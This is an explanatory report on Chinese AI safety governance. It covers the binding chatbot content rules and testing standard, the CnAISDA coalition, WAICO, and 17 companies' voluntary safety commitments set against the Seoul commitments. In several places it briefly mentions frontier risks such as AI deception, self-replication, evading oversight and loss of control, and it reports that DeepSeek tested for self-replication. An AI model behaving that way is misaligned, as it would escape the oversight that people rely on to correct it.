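# Chinese AI safety institutes, voluntary corporate commitments, and limits on public debate about AI risk

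## AI safety policy in China: who makes it and what it covers

China's AI safety policy consists of party directives, government regulations, technical standards and company pledges. It addresses two largely unrelated kinds of danger. One is that chatbots might show the public pornography, slander, false news or calls to overthrow the political system. The other is that the most capable models, which researchers call frontier AI, might build a weapon or break into computer networks, help a person do so, or act against their operators' intentions without anyone being able to stop them. Binding rules govern chatbot content in great detail. China has relied mostly on voluntary documents for frontier risk, although regulators began to write firmer rules in 2026.

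The Communist Party sets the direction of China's AI policy, and its aims go well beyond avoiding harm. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The newer AI Plus plan aims to spread AI through the whole economy. Safety rules have to fit around these targets. The party also limits what citizens may publish against its policies, including some criticism of AI.

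### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, AI researchers mostly use "safety" for preventing accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for defending against attackers or, in politics, protecting the state. Translators have to decide which one a text means. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated China's national standard for testing chatbots. The standard's Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title, but CSET's translators chose "safety" in most places because the text concerns accidents and unforeseen problems more than deliberate sabotage. Neither word fits well, since the first risk the standard lists is incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

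Party documents also use *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", ambiguously. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee that sets domestic goals about once every five years, called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". According to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, the official English version used "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had used "security". But the plenum also listed AI with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters as a matter of national and public security. Neither fear of losing control of AI nor censorship explains every use of *anquan*.

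The word also appears in the formula officials use for the balance they want, 发展和安全并重 ("equal emphasis on development and security"). The formula is in Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI that form the core of the binding rules. It gives regulators no guidance when the two aims conflict. A party study guide to the plenum leaned towards caution, stating that safety must not be sacrificed for development.

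The 2023 measures, by contrast, became somewhat more lenient during drafting. The April draft required providers to apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The July text kept that requirement only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's pseudonymous account of how officials apply the rules, also describes a strict draft that became a more lenient regulation.

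### Who decides and who advises

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important agency for chatbots. It is both a state regulator and the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and its website carries both names. Two other agencies have a large say and more reason to want AI companies to grow. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates the technology industry, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state's economic planner. Both signed the 2023 measures, along with the CAC, the ministries of education, public security, and science and technology, and the broadcasting regulator.

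A second group of bodies advises, writes standards or runs tests. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, turns broad regulations into checklists and pass marks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under MIIT. Concordia AI found that CAICT's 2024 reports discussed loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAICT also provides the secretariat of an industry group, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). In April 2024, the two launched a safety benchmark that mostly covered ethics, data security and content. Universities and state-backed laboratories do much of the technical research.

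These circles overlap a good deal. About forty organisations drafted the chatbot standard that CSET translated, among them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, Tsinghua and Fudan universities, and the developers Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The developers therefore helped write a test that they have to pass. Industry helps write technical standards in most countries, so this doesn't by itself make the test weak, but it is one way that commercial interests influence the rules.

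### The binding rules on content

The interim measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. They do not cover models that a company or university builds and keeps in-house.

The central duty in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is in Article 4, which requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. According to the English text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the article also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Further clauses deal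 with discrimination, intellectual property and privacy, much as a European law might.

Providers are responsible for the output as its producers. If illegal content appears, they must stop it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, and to prosecution if someone has committed a crime.

On 31 July 2023, before the measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a note for the law firm Han Kun). The operator told developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China, and cited older rules on synthetic media.

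### How a company gets a chatbot approved

Article 17 requires providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. Officials apply this rule to publicly available chatbots and image generators, and Concordia AI compares the process to a licensing regime.

The company has to prepare two files, an arrangement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing". The file on the algorithm goes to the central CAC. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents for it: a letter of commitment, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text it proposes to make public. The file on the generative AI service itself goes to the CAC's provincial office.

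For the service file the company has to show that its model gives acceptable answers. TC260 published a method for this in February 2024 and then turned it into the national standard that CSET translated, in force since 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern core socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial violations and seven the rights of other people; the last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The company compiles at least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates, and at least 2,000 test questions, with monthly ones. Each of the 17 risks to do with socialist values and discrimination needs 50 questions or more, each of the others only 20. The company also needs 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse. Testers then draw samples, and the standard sets these marks:

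| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risk questions | 1,000 questions by hand, 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refusals |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refusals |

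The questions a model must not refuse (last row) have to cover China's system, beliefs, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a developer therefore has to train a model that discusses these subjects within the limits, rather than one that declines everything political. But the 90% pass mark allows 100 answers in 1,000 to fail, and the sizes of the question banks appear in an appendix "for reference". CSET's editors find it unclear how far the more stringent parts can be enforced, given the fierce competition among Chinese companies and how quickly they replace their models.

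Concordia AI reports that regulators get access to the model before launch and check its performance themselves, rather than relying only on the company's own results, and that both the provincial and national offices must approve it. Under the Guangzhou guide, the provincial office forwards the file to the national CAC, which publishes a number for each approved service. The company must then display the model's name and number in the app or on its product page. After launch, it must have monitoring staff, suspend service to users who repeatedly enter illegal content, and repeat its internal assessment after important updates.

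A firm that builds an app on another developer's approved model follows a shorter procedure through its local CAC office. Officials call the shorter procedure registration (*dengji*) and the full one filing (*bei'an*), though English accounts often use "registration" for both.

The number of services that have completed filing rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps that took the shorter path. The announcement gives no figure for refusals, so the failure rate is unknown. Still, almost 500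 services completed filing in ten months, so the procedure has not stopped Chinese companies from launching products.

The rules' effect on chatbots' answers is harder to measure. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu tested four Chinese models in early 2024. Developers seem to use two methods: training that steers a model towards approved values, and a keyword filter that makes the user restart the conversation when a banned term such as Tiananmen Square comes up. Yu compared versions on Chinese sites with versions on Hugging Face, a foreign platform where developers publish their models. Asked whether the state should punish people for mocking national leaders, Alibaba's Qianwen defended free speech on Hugging Face. On the Chinese platform, it said the answer depended on the type of regime, and when questioned further it denied that free speech was a universal standard. DeepSeek's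 model kept to the party line on both platforms, which suggests that a published model retains this kind of training but not the Chinese site's filter. Yu asked few questions, some models contradicted themselves when asked again, and all four are long out of date. But the current standard still calls for keyword lists and recommends safety training, so developers probably still use both methods.

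### The lighter treatment of frontier risk

None of the standard's 31 risks covers an AI system helping to make a weapon, attacking a network or escaping human control. Concordia AI notes that TC260's February 2024 document mentioned "long-term risks" such as deception and self-replication, but these were never added to the list that companies test against.

Chinese authorities have expressed concern about biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control of AI mainly in non-binding documents. One is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which discusses all three risks but does not have the force of a formal standard. Chinese developers' safety pledges are also voluntary, and a general AI law, which would be the obvious place to set binding duties, has long been delayed.

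Regulators have gone furthest on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy in May 2026 that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. Work has also begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable. They rely on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and have not proposed independent monitors inside the companies.

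### What an AI safety institute does

Some governments have set up a specialised body to deal with frontier AI risk. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of a government department and has its own technical staff, who test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice with biological weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or evading oversight. Leading developers let the institute examine some models before release, and it publishes some of its findings. The American institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a stronger focus on national security and American competitiveness. Both institutes depend on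 developers' cooperation and cannot block a release.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews chatbots before their public release and can withhold approval. But its reviews follow a standard that tests for forbidden content, and it would not review a dangerous model that a company used only in-house. Concordia AI found that China had no national institute for frontier risk at the start of 2025. The city governments of Shanghai and Beijing had each set up a safety laboratory in 2024, and several government-backed groups were running their own evaluations. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions formed a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

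## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight Chinese universities, research institutes and think tanks. Its founders introduced it as China's version of an AI safety institute on 11 February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. It has an English website, an address at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the backing of several of the most prominent people in Chinese AI policy. It seems to have no staff or budget of its own, and it does not test models, although some of its members do.

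### How it came about

In November 2023, a vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation to the summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. China signed the closing declaration, which acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit six months later, but China did not sign the statement in which other governments agreed to build a network of safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some Chinese scientists joined a few of the meetings as individuals, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from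 DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

It is still unclear whether China chose not to attend the San Francisco meeting or the organisers excluded it. The lack of an institute can't be the whole explanation, because Kenya and Australia had none either and were still invited, as Elmgren and Guest noted that week in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* They suspected that Beijing feared the embarrassment of copying a Western model to join a Western-led group and then possibly being refused. Some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China even to Bletchley.

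Several Chinese scientists wanted China to have an AI safety institute. In June 2024, Chinese panellists responded favourably to the idea in front of foreign guests at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory. In July, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called on China to found one and join the growing network of such institutes. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Also in July, the Communist Party's Third Plenum called for AI oversight systems, which many observers took as a hint that China would create an institute.

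Several groups put themselves forward over the following months. Shanghai had launched a local safety body in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September. Its head is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI risk. The institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Elmgren and Guest thought both cities' bodies were seeking promotion to national level. Zeng had also shown a slide at the United Nations in September that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of a safety institute. That name is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA later used. When CnAISDA published its list of members, the Beijing institute was not on it, though Zeng was listed among the association's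 experts.

Foreign governments that wanted to discuss AI safety with China in this period had to work out for themselves whom to call. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by Elmgren and Guest for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to answer that question in October 2024. They searched public sources for government-linked Chinese bodies that did the same kinds of work as the British and American institutes, and recommended five:

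- CAICT, for testing models
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for technical research and international cooperation
- the standards committee TC260, for standards
- Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, for international cooperation
- BAAI, also for international cooperation

No single body covered all the functions. Four months later, all of these bodies except TC260 were part of CnAISDA. The Tsinghua institute took part through its university, and the others were members.

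The launch came with little notice. An English website with many dead links was online by early February 2025, and the official list of Paris side events called CnAISDA "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". At the event, the founders presented six proposals for international cooperation. They wanted the United Nations to be the central forum for governance, with safety institutes leading a dialogue on common risks. They also wanted scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is a little weaker, calling for early warning of such systems without mentioning thresholds.

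### The members and what they bring

DigiChina found eight institutions on the website. Most of what follows about their work comes from IAPS and from the fullest study of the association, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment, June 2025).

| Member | What it brings |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The association's address and phone number; centres led by Andrew Yao (computer science), Xue Lan (AI policy) and Fu Ying (international security) |
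| Peking University | A research group on keeping AI systems in line with human values |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's work on AI ethics, governance and safety |
| BAAI | Model development, a yearly conference with a safety forum, and contacts with Western scientists |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Model development and widely used software for testing models |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Co-host of the Paris launch |
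| CAICT | Model tests, advice to government, and influence over companies through an industry alliance |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Services to government and industry associations |

Tsinghua is clearly at the centre of the association. Xue advises the State Council. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the association's public advocate, though its website does not mention her.

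CCID stands out among the members because it belongs to MIIT, does some work for the military industry, and had played only a small part in international discussion of AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, as it does for the semiconductor industry's association, or to represent industrial development in a group whose other members are mostly interested in safety.

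CnAISDA has expertise and good connections, but the bodies with direct power over AI companies are outside it. Neither the CAC, which approves chatbots, nor TC260, which wrote the test for them, is a member.

### Why a coalition

Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, explain the coalition as a way for the government to avoid choosing among several institutions with a claim to the role. Promoting an institute in either Beijing or Shanghai would have slighted the other city. A coalition let each member keep its own work and gain some standing abroad. It also let the party decide later who, if anyone, should test Chinese models for dangerous capabilities.

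Canada, France and India had already built their institutes out of existing organisations when China did the same. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, compares China's arrangement with the way Beijing governs semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology, where several overlapping bodies share the work.

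A coalition with no central staff can do little that its members would not have done anyway, but it does give foreigners a single point of contact. Elmgren and Guest had named the lack of one as a disadvantage of having no institute, since a foreign government might spend its time on a Chinese body that had no influence.

### The name

The organisation's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name replaces "Research Network" with "Association" and puts safety before development.

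Singer and colleagues think the word order may be deliberate, with safety first for foreign audiences and development first at home. That fits the official formula of giving equal weight to development and *anquan*, which DigiChina describes as one of Xi Jinping's core messages. A Chinese body devoted to safety alone would have looked unusual. The change from "network" to "association" may have been meant to avoid confusion with an existing international network of safety institutes. Fu wrote "Network" in an English newspaper article the day after the launch, so the founders may not have settled on a translation.

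### Compared with the British and American institutes

In June 2025, Singer and two colleagues found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad, and that it was not set up to test models at home. The three reached the same view later that year in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers. The table combines their findings on the association with their figures for Britain.

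| | CnAISDA | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation abroad | Its main purpose | One task among several; the US institute first chaired the international network |
| Testing models | None of its own, though some members run tests | Both test frontier models for dangerous capabilities |
| Staff | None of its own | UK: more than 100 full-time |
| Budget | None of its own | UK: £50 million a year |
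| Legal powers | None known | Neither can block a release |

The difference in legal powers is small. The gap in access to models before release is larger, since CnAISDA has no known agreement with any developer. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office.

A Chinese institute could gain influence without any legal powers. If the CAC's approval process for chatbots included tests by a CnAISDA member, for example of whether they help with biological weapons, the association would matter much more to developers than it does now.

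### What has changed since June 2025

A month after the Carnegie paper, the association held its first big public event, a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), this was the first time a main session of the conference had dealt explicitly with AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who now warn about its dangers, took part. So did Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, who warned that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The organisers also released an updated version of Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments.

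At the plenary, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, the state's economic planner, said that the members had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI describes this as the first public confirmation of state backing by an official. Earlier public evidence had come from CnAISDA's own circle, chiefly from Fu. Singer and colleagues had guessed that the NDRC was the association's government sponsor. Huo's remark is consistent with that guess but doesn't confirm it, since he didn't name a department.

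Despite the association's official backing, the Carnegie researchers still found no dedicated staff, separate budget or Chinese-language website in their follow-up. China also did not quickly join the international network after the launch. When the network's directors met in Vancouver in 2025, Australia's Department of Industry listed representatives of nine members, and China was not among them.

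The clearest evidence of CnAISDA's work in 2026 is a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, held on 18 July at that year's Shanghai conference. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) gives the hosts' account. Yao opened by discussing the risks of misuse, loss of control over AI systems working on long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented the Tsinghua team's progress on automated testing. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety practices are. The participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and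 what role AI safety research institutions should play.

The agenda was more technical than at the Paris launch, and the hosts said CnAISDA would continue to advance research on evaluating frontier models. But the tests they described belonged to individual members, and the hosts still called the association a platform for dialogue and cooperation between China and foreign institutes. On this evidence, the Carnegie finding still held in July 2026.

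The association's members have changed more than the association itself. Paul Triolo, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues' report, argues that China is dividing the work between Shanghai, which is building the infrastructure for testing frontier models, and Beijing, where researchers decide which risks to test for. In his view, foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was were asking the wrong question. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is part of this wider group, although it was not on CnAISDA's original list. Zeng's team there has developed a set of tests, ForesightSafety Bench, as part of research that extends to catastrophic and existential risks.

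Triolo is enthusiastic about this, but he notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most capable of the testers, develops its own models and would be judging its competitors. He also found little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that regulators automatically act on its results. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, was more pessimistic. His contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice still meant information control, and he found loss of control largely absent from companies' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. The two accounts are compatible if the research institutes have moved faster than the regulators and companies they hope to influence.

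### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, at the same conference where CnAISDA held its plenary, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global body for AI cooperation. Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in October. According to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026), no country publicly joined for a year. Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kenya, but no major Western democracy.

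It was reasonable to expect WAICO to displace CnAISDA, because both exist largely to give China a voice in AI governance abroad and WAICO has far more political weight. China's foreign minister signed for it, and Xi praised it in his first in-person speech at the conference. WAICO also has more to offer than CnAISDA, which has nothing comparable to the 5,000 AI training places that Xi promised people from developing countries over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

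So far the two bodies have done different jobs. WAICO brings together governments, mostly from developing countries, and its programme covers training, computing power and access to data. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives the aim of its founding agreement as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but its members did not join for safety research. CnAISDA deals with researchers and other safety institutes, many of them in countries that stayed out of WAICO. British and American participants attended its evening dialogue two days after the signing. A country can belong to both WAICO and the international network of safety institutes, and Kenya was a founding member of each.

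WAICO may still take over part of CnAISDA's original programme. The last of the six proposals in Paris was to help developing countries build their capacity for AI safety, including platforms for testing, and WAICO is much better placed to pay for that. It could also work on standards for testing models. Graylin recommends that Western countries take part in any such work rather than boycott the organisation. He thinks China does intend WAICO to compete with the UN's own efforts, but that its programme overlaps so much with a proposed UN fund that the two could work together. The early evidence is that CnAISDA has lost attention to WAICO but kept its function, though WAICO was so new when Graylin wrote that the forecast of displacement could still prove right.

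### An opening for worried scientists, or a diplomatic front

The case for optimism about CnAISDA rests on the people behind it. Yao told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* that year warning of an irreversible loss of human control. Zeng signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three did so before China had a safety institute to promote, so they are unlikely to have taken up the concern for diplomatic effect.

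The Paris proposals also suggest that CnAISDA was not founded only to keep up appearances. By early 2025 other countries were losing interest in catastrophic risk. France and India had announced their own institutes in January, and neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founders could have dropped the subject too, but they included existential risk in their proposals.

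The case for scepticism is that the government has endorsed the association but, as far as outsiders can tell, given it very little else. The association's website is only in English, which makes it of little use for changing policy in China. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the founders, think that the state supports the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and that economic growth remains the leadership's priority.

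Fu's article after the launch also shows how easily safety diplomacy can serve Chinese industry. In it, she defended open-source models, which many Chinese companies release for anyone to download and modify. Bengio had warned that releasing ever more powerful models in this way could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems. Her position is respectable and shared by many Western researchers, but it is harder to reconcile with the first of the Paris proposals, a request for the ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

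There is some, though thin, evidence that the founders' concerns have reached the top of the party. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, held a study session on AI. The official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may have influenced this language. But Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the session, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of the association. He too has since warned that self-improving AI systems could escape human control, so the party leadership may be hearing about the danger from several sources.

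Both readings are probably right, since one concerns what the scientists believe and the other why the state backs them. The founders' worry looks sincere, and the government has found a diplomatic use for it that requires almost nothing of the state and does not constrain Chinese developers. The United States limited even that use in March 2025 by putting BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it makes joint technical work with BAAI, one of CnAISDA's main members, legally risky.

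A budget for the association, or a test of a Chinese model published under its own name, would be good evidence that the scientists had gained influence in China. The Institute for AI International Governance mentioned neither in its July 2026 account.

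## The safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), a voluntary pledge that CAICT organised through its industry alliance, the AIIA. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, inform the public and do safety research. The pledge does not commit them to set risk limits or to withhold models that exceed them. Even so, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls it the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety.

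### The signatories and the Seoul model

Four of the signatories are start-ups that build large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Most of the big technology companies signed too, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance (through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine). The others were four older AI companies (iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm), the security firm 360, and two state-owned telecoms groups, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. The unofficial English text, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest".

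Moonshot, an Alibaba-backed start-up whose reasoning models competed with OpenAI's at the time, did not sign. Five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE.

The drafters probably worked from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found identical wording in places and good reason to think that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached other Chinese companies.

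The Seoul commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), centre on a procedure for severe risks. Each company decides in advance which risks it would find intolerable, checks how close its models come to that threshold, and explains how it will keep them below it. If no safeguard can keep a model below the threshold, the company does not develop or release it. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks covering these steps before the next summit, in France in February 2025. UK government officials stressed in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

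By early 2025, Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not signed by that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

### The six commitments

Each of the 17 Chinese companies promised to name someone responsible for AI safety and to set up a specialised team to manage risk from development through to use. The Seoul signatories also agreed to assign roles and responsibilities, but they promised sufficient resources as well, which the Chinese text does not mention. Neither document gives a safety team the power to stop a release.

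*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT's report on how industry manages AI safety, says that large companies usually place AI safety in a single business department, which then struggles to coordinate the engineers, IT staff and lawyers.

The same commitment covers open-source releases, for which the companies promised "appropriate safety measures". The Seoul text has no such line, and the addition is useful because open releases are so common in China. But the drafters did not specify any measures, and CAICT has since conceded that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source AI.

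**Model testing.** The Chinese companies and the Seoul signatories both promised red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. The Chinese companies agreed to do this before every release or update. For large models, they said they would focus on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are mostly tests of whether a product is reliable. The Seoul signatories promised to look for "severe and novel threats", to use both internal and outside testers, and to assess risks during training where appropriate. A Chinese signatory could meet its commitment without checking whether its model helps people make weapons, and without testing a model that it uses only in-house.

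Some companies may do more than they promised. In *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says, as China promotes safety*, Chow cites a person familiar with the matter who said DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results or respond to Chow's request for comment.

**Data protection.** The companies promised to detect data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data. They also agreed to encrypt business data, control access to it, and stop models from leaking trade secrets or users' private information. The Seoul commitments have no real counterpart to this, because their signatories were more worried about theft of the model. The Seoul signatories promised to protect unreleased model weights, which the Chinese text does not mention, from hackers and their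 own staff. Weights are the trained parameters that would let a thief run the model.

Under the **infrastructure security** commitment, the companies agreed to monitor the hardware and software that their AI runs on, attack these systems themselves in regular penetration tests, and prepare a response to incidents. This is more detailed than anything in the Seoul commitments, though Seoul signatories also promised to reward outsiders who find and report flaws. It is probably the easiest of the six commitments to keep, since it is close to ordinary cybersecurity. CAICT reports, for example, that a Tencent laboratory has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for weaknesses, and that iFlytek runs penetration tests on its training platform.

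The companies promised to disclose their safety measures and to tell the public about each model's capabilities, suitable uses, limitations and possible risks. Seoul signatories made a similar promise about capabilities and limitations. They also agreed to publish a safety framework and report how they are carrying it out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. In addition, they agreed to share more information with their home governments and to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing their models.

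The Chinese text includes a commitment to public reporting, but it sets no deadline or format and does not require companies to publish test results. A company may even disclose the risks in its service agreement, which few users read.

**Safety research.** This commitment came closest to addressing loss of control. The companies promised to study risks in agents and in "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that run on AI, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". They also promised to share their findings with the public. Seoul signatories agreed to prioritize research on the risks frontier models pose to society, but their commitments don't mention agents or robots. Research alone changes little, and the Chinese companies did not say what they would do if they found that a system was uncontrollable.

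### Why there are no thresholds

The closest thing to a threshold in the Chinese text is a promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese phrase, 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, literally means baselines that fit actual needs, and a company could easily count commercial needs among them. Seoul signatories have to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and define the limits clearly enough to tell whether a model has crossed them. A Chinese company can set its baseline privately and change it later, and the text does not require it to hold back a model that falls short.

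CAICT clearly knew about thresholds. When it followed up with the signatories in early 2025, it pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Its 2026 report recommends that companies decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and again uses OpenAI as the example. Its example of red lines is Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. The report describes the Seoul commitments only as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and omits the promise to withhold a model.

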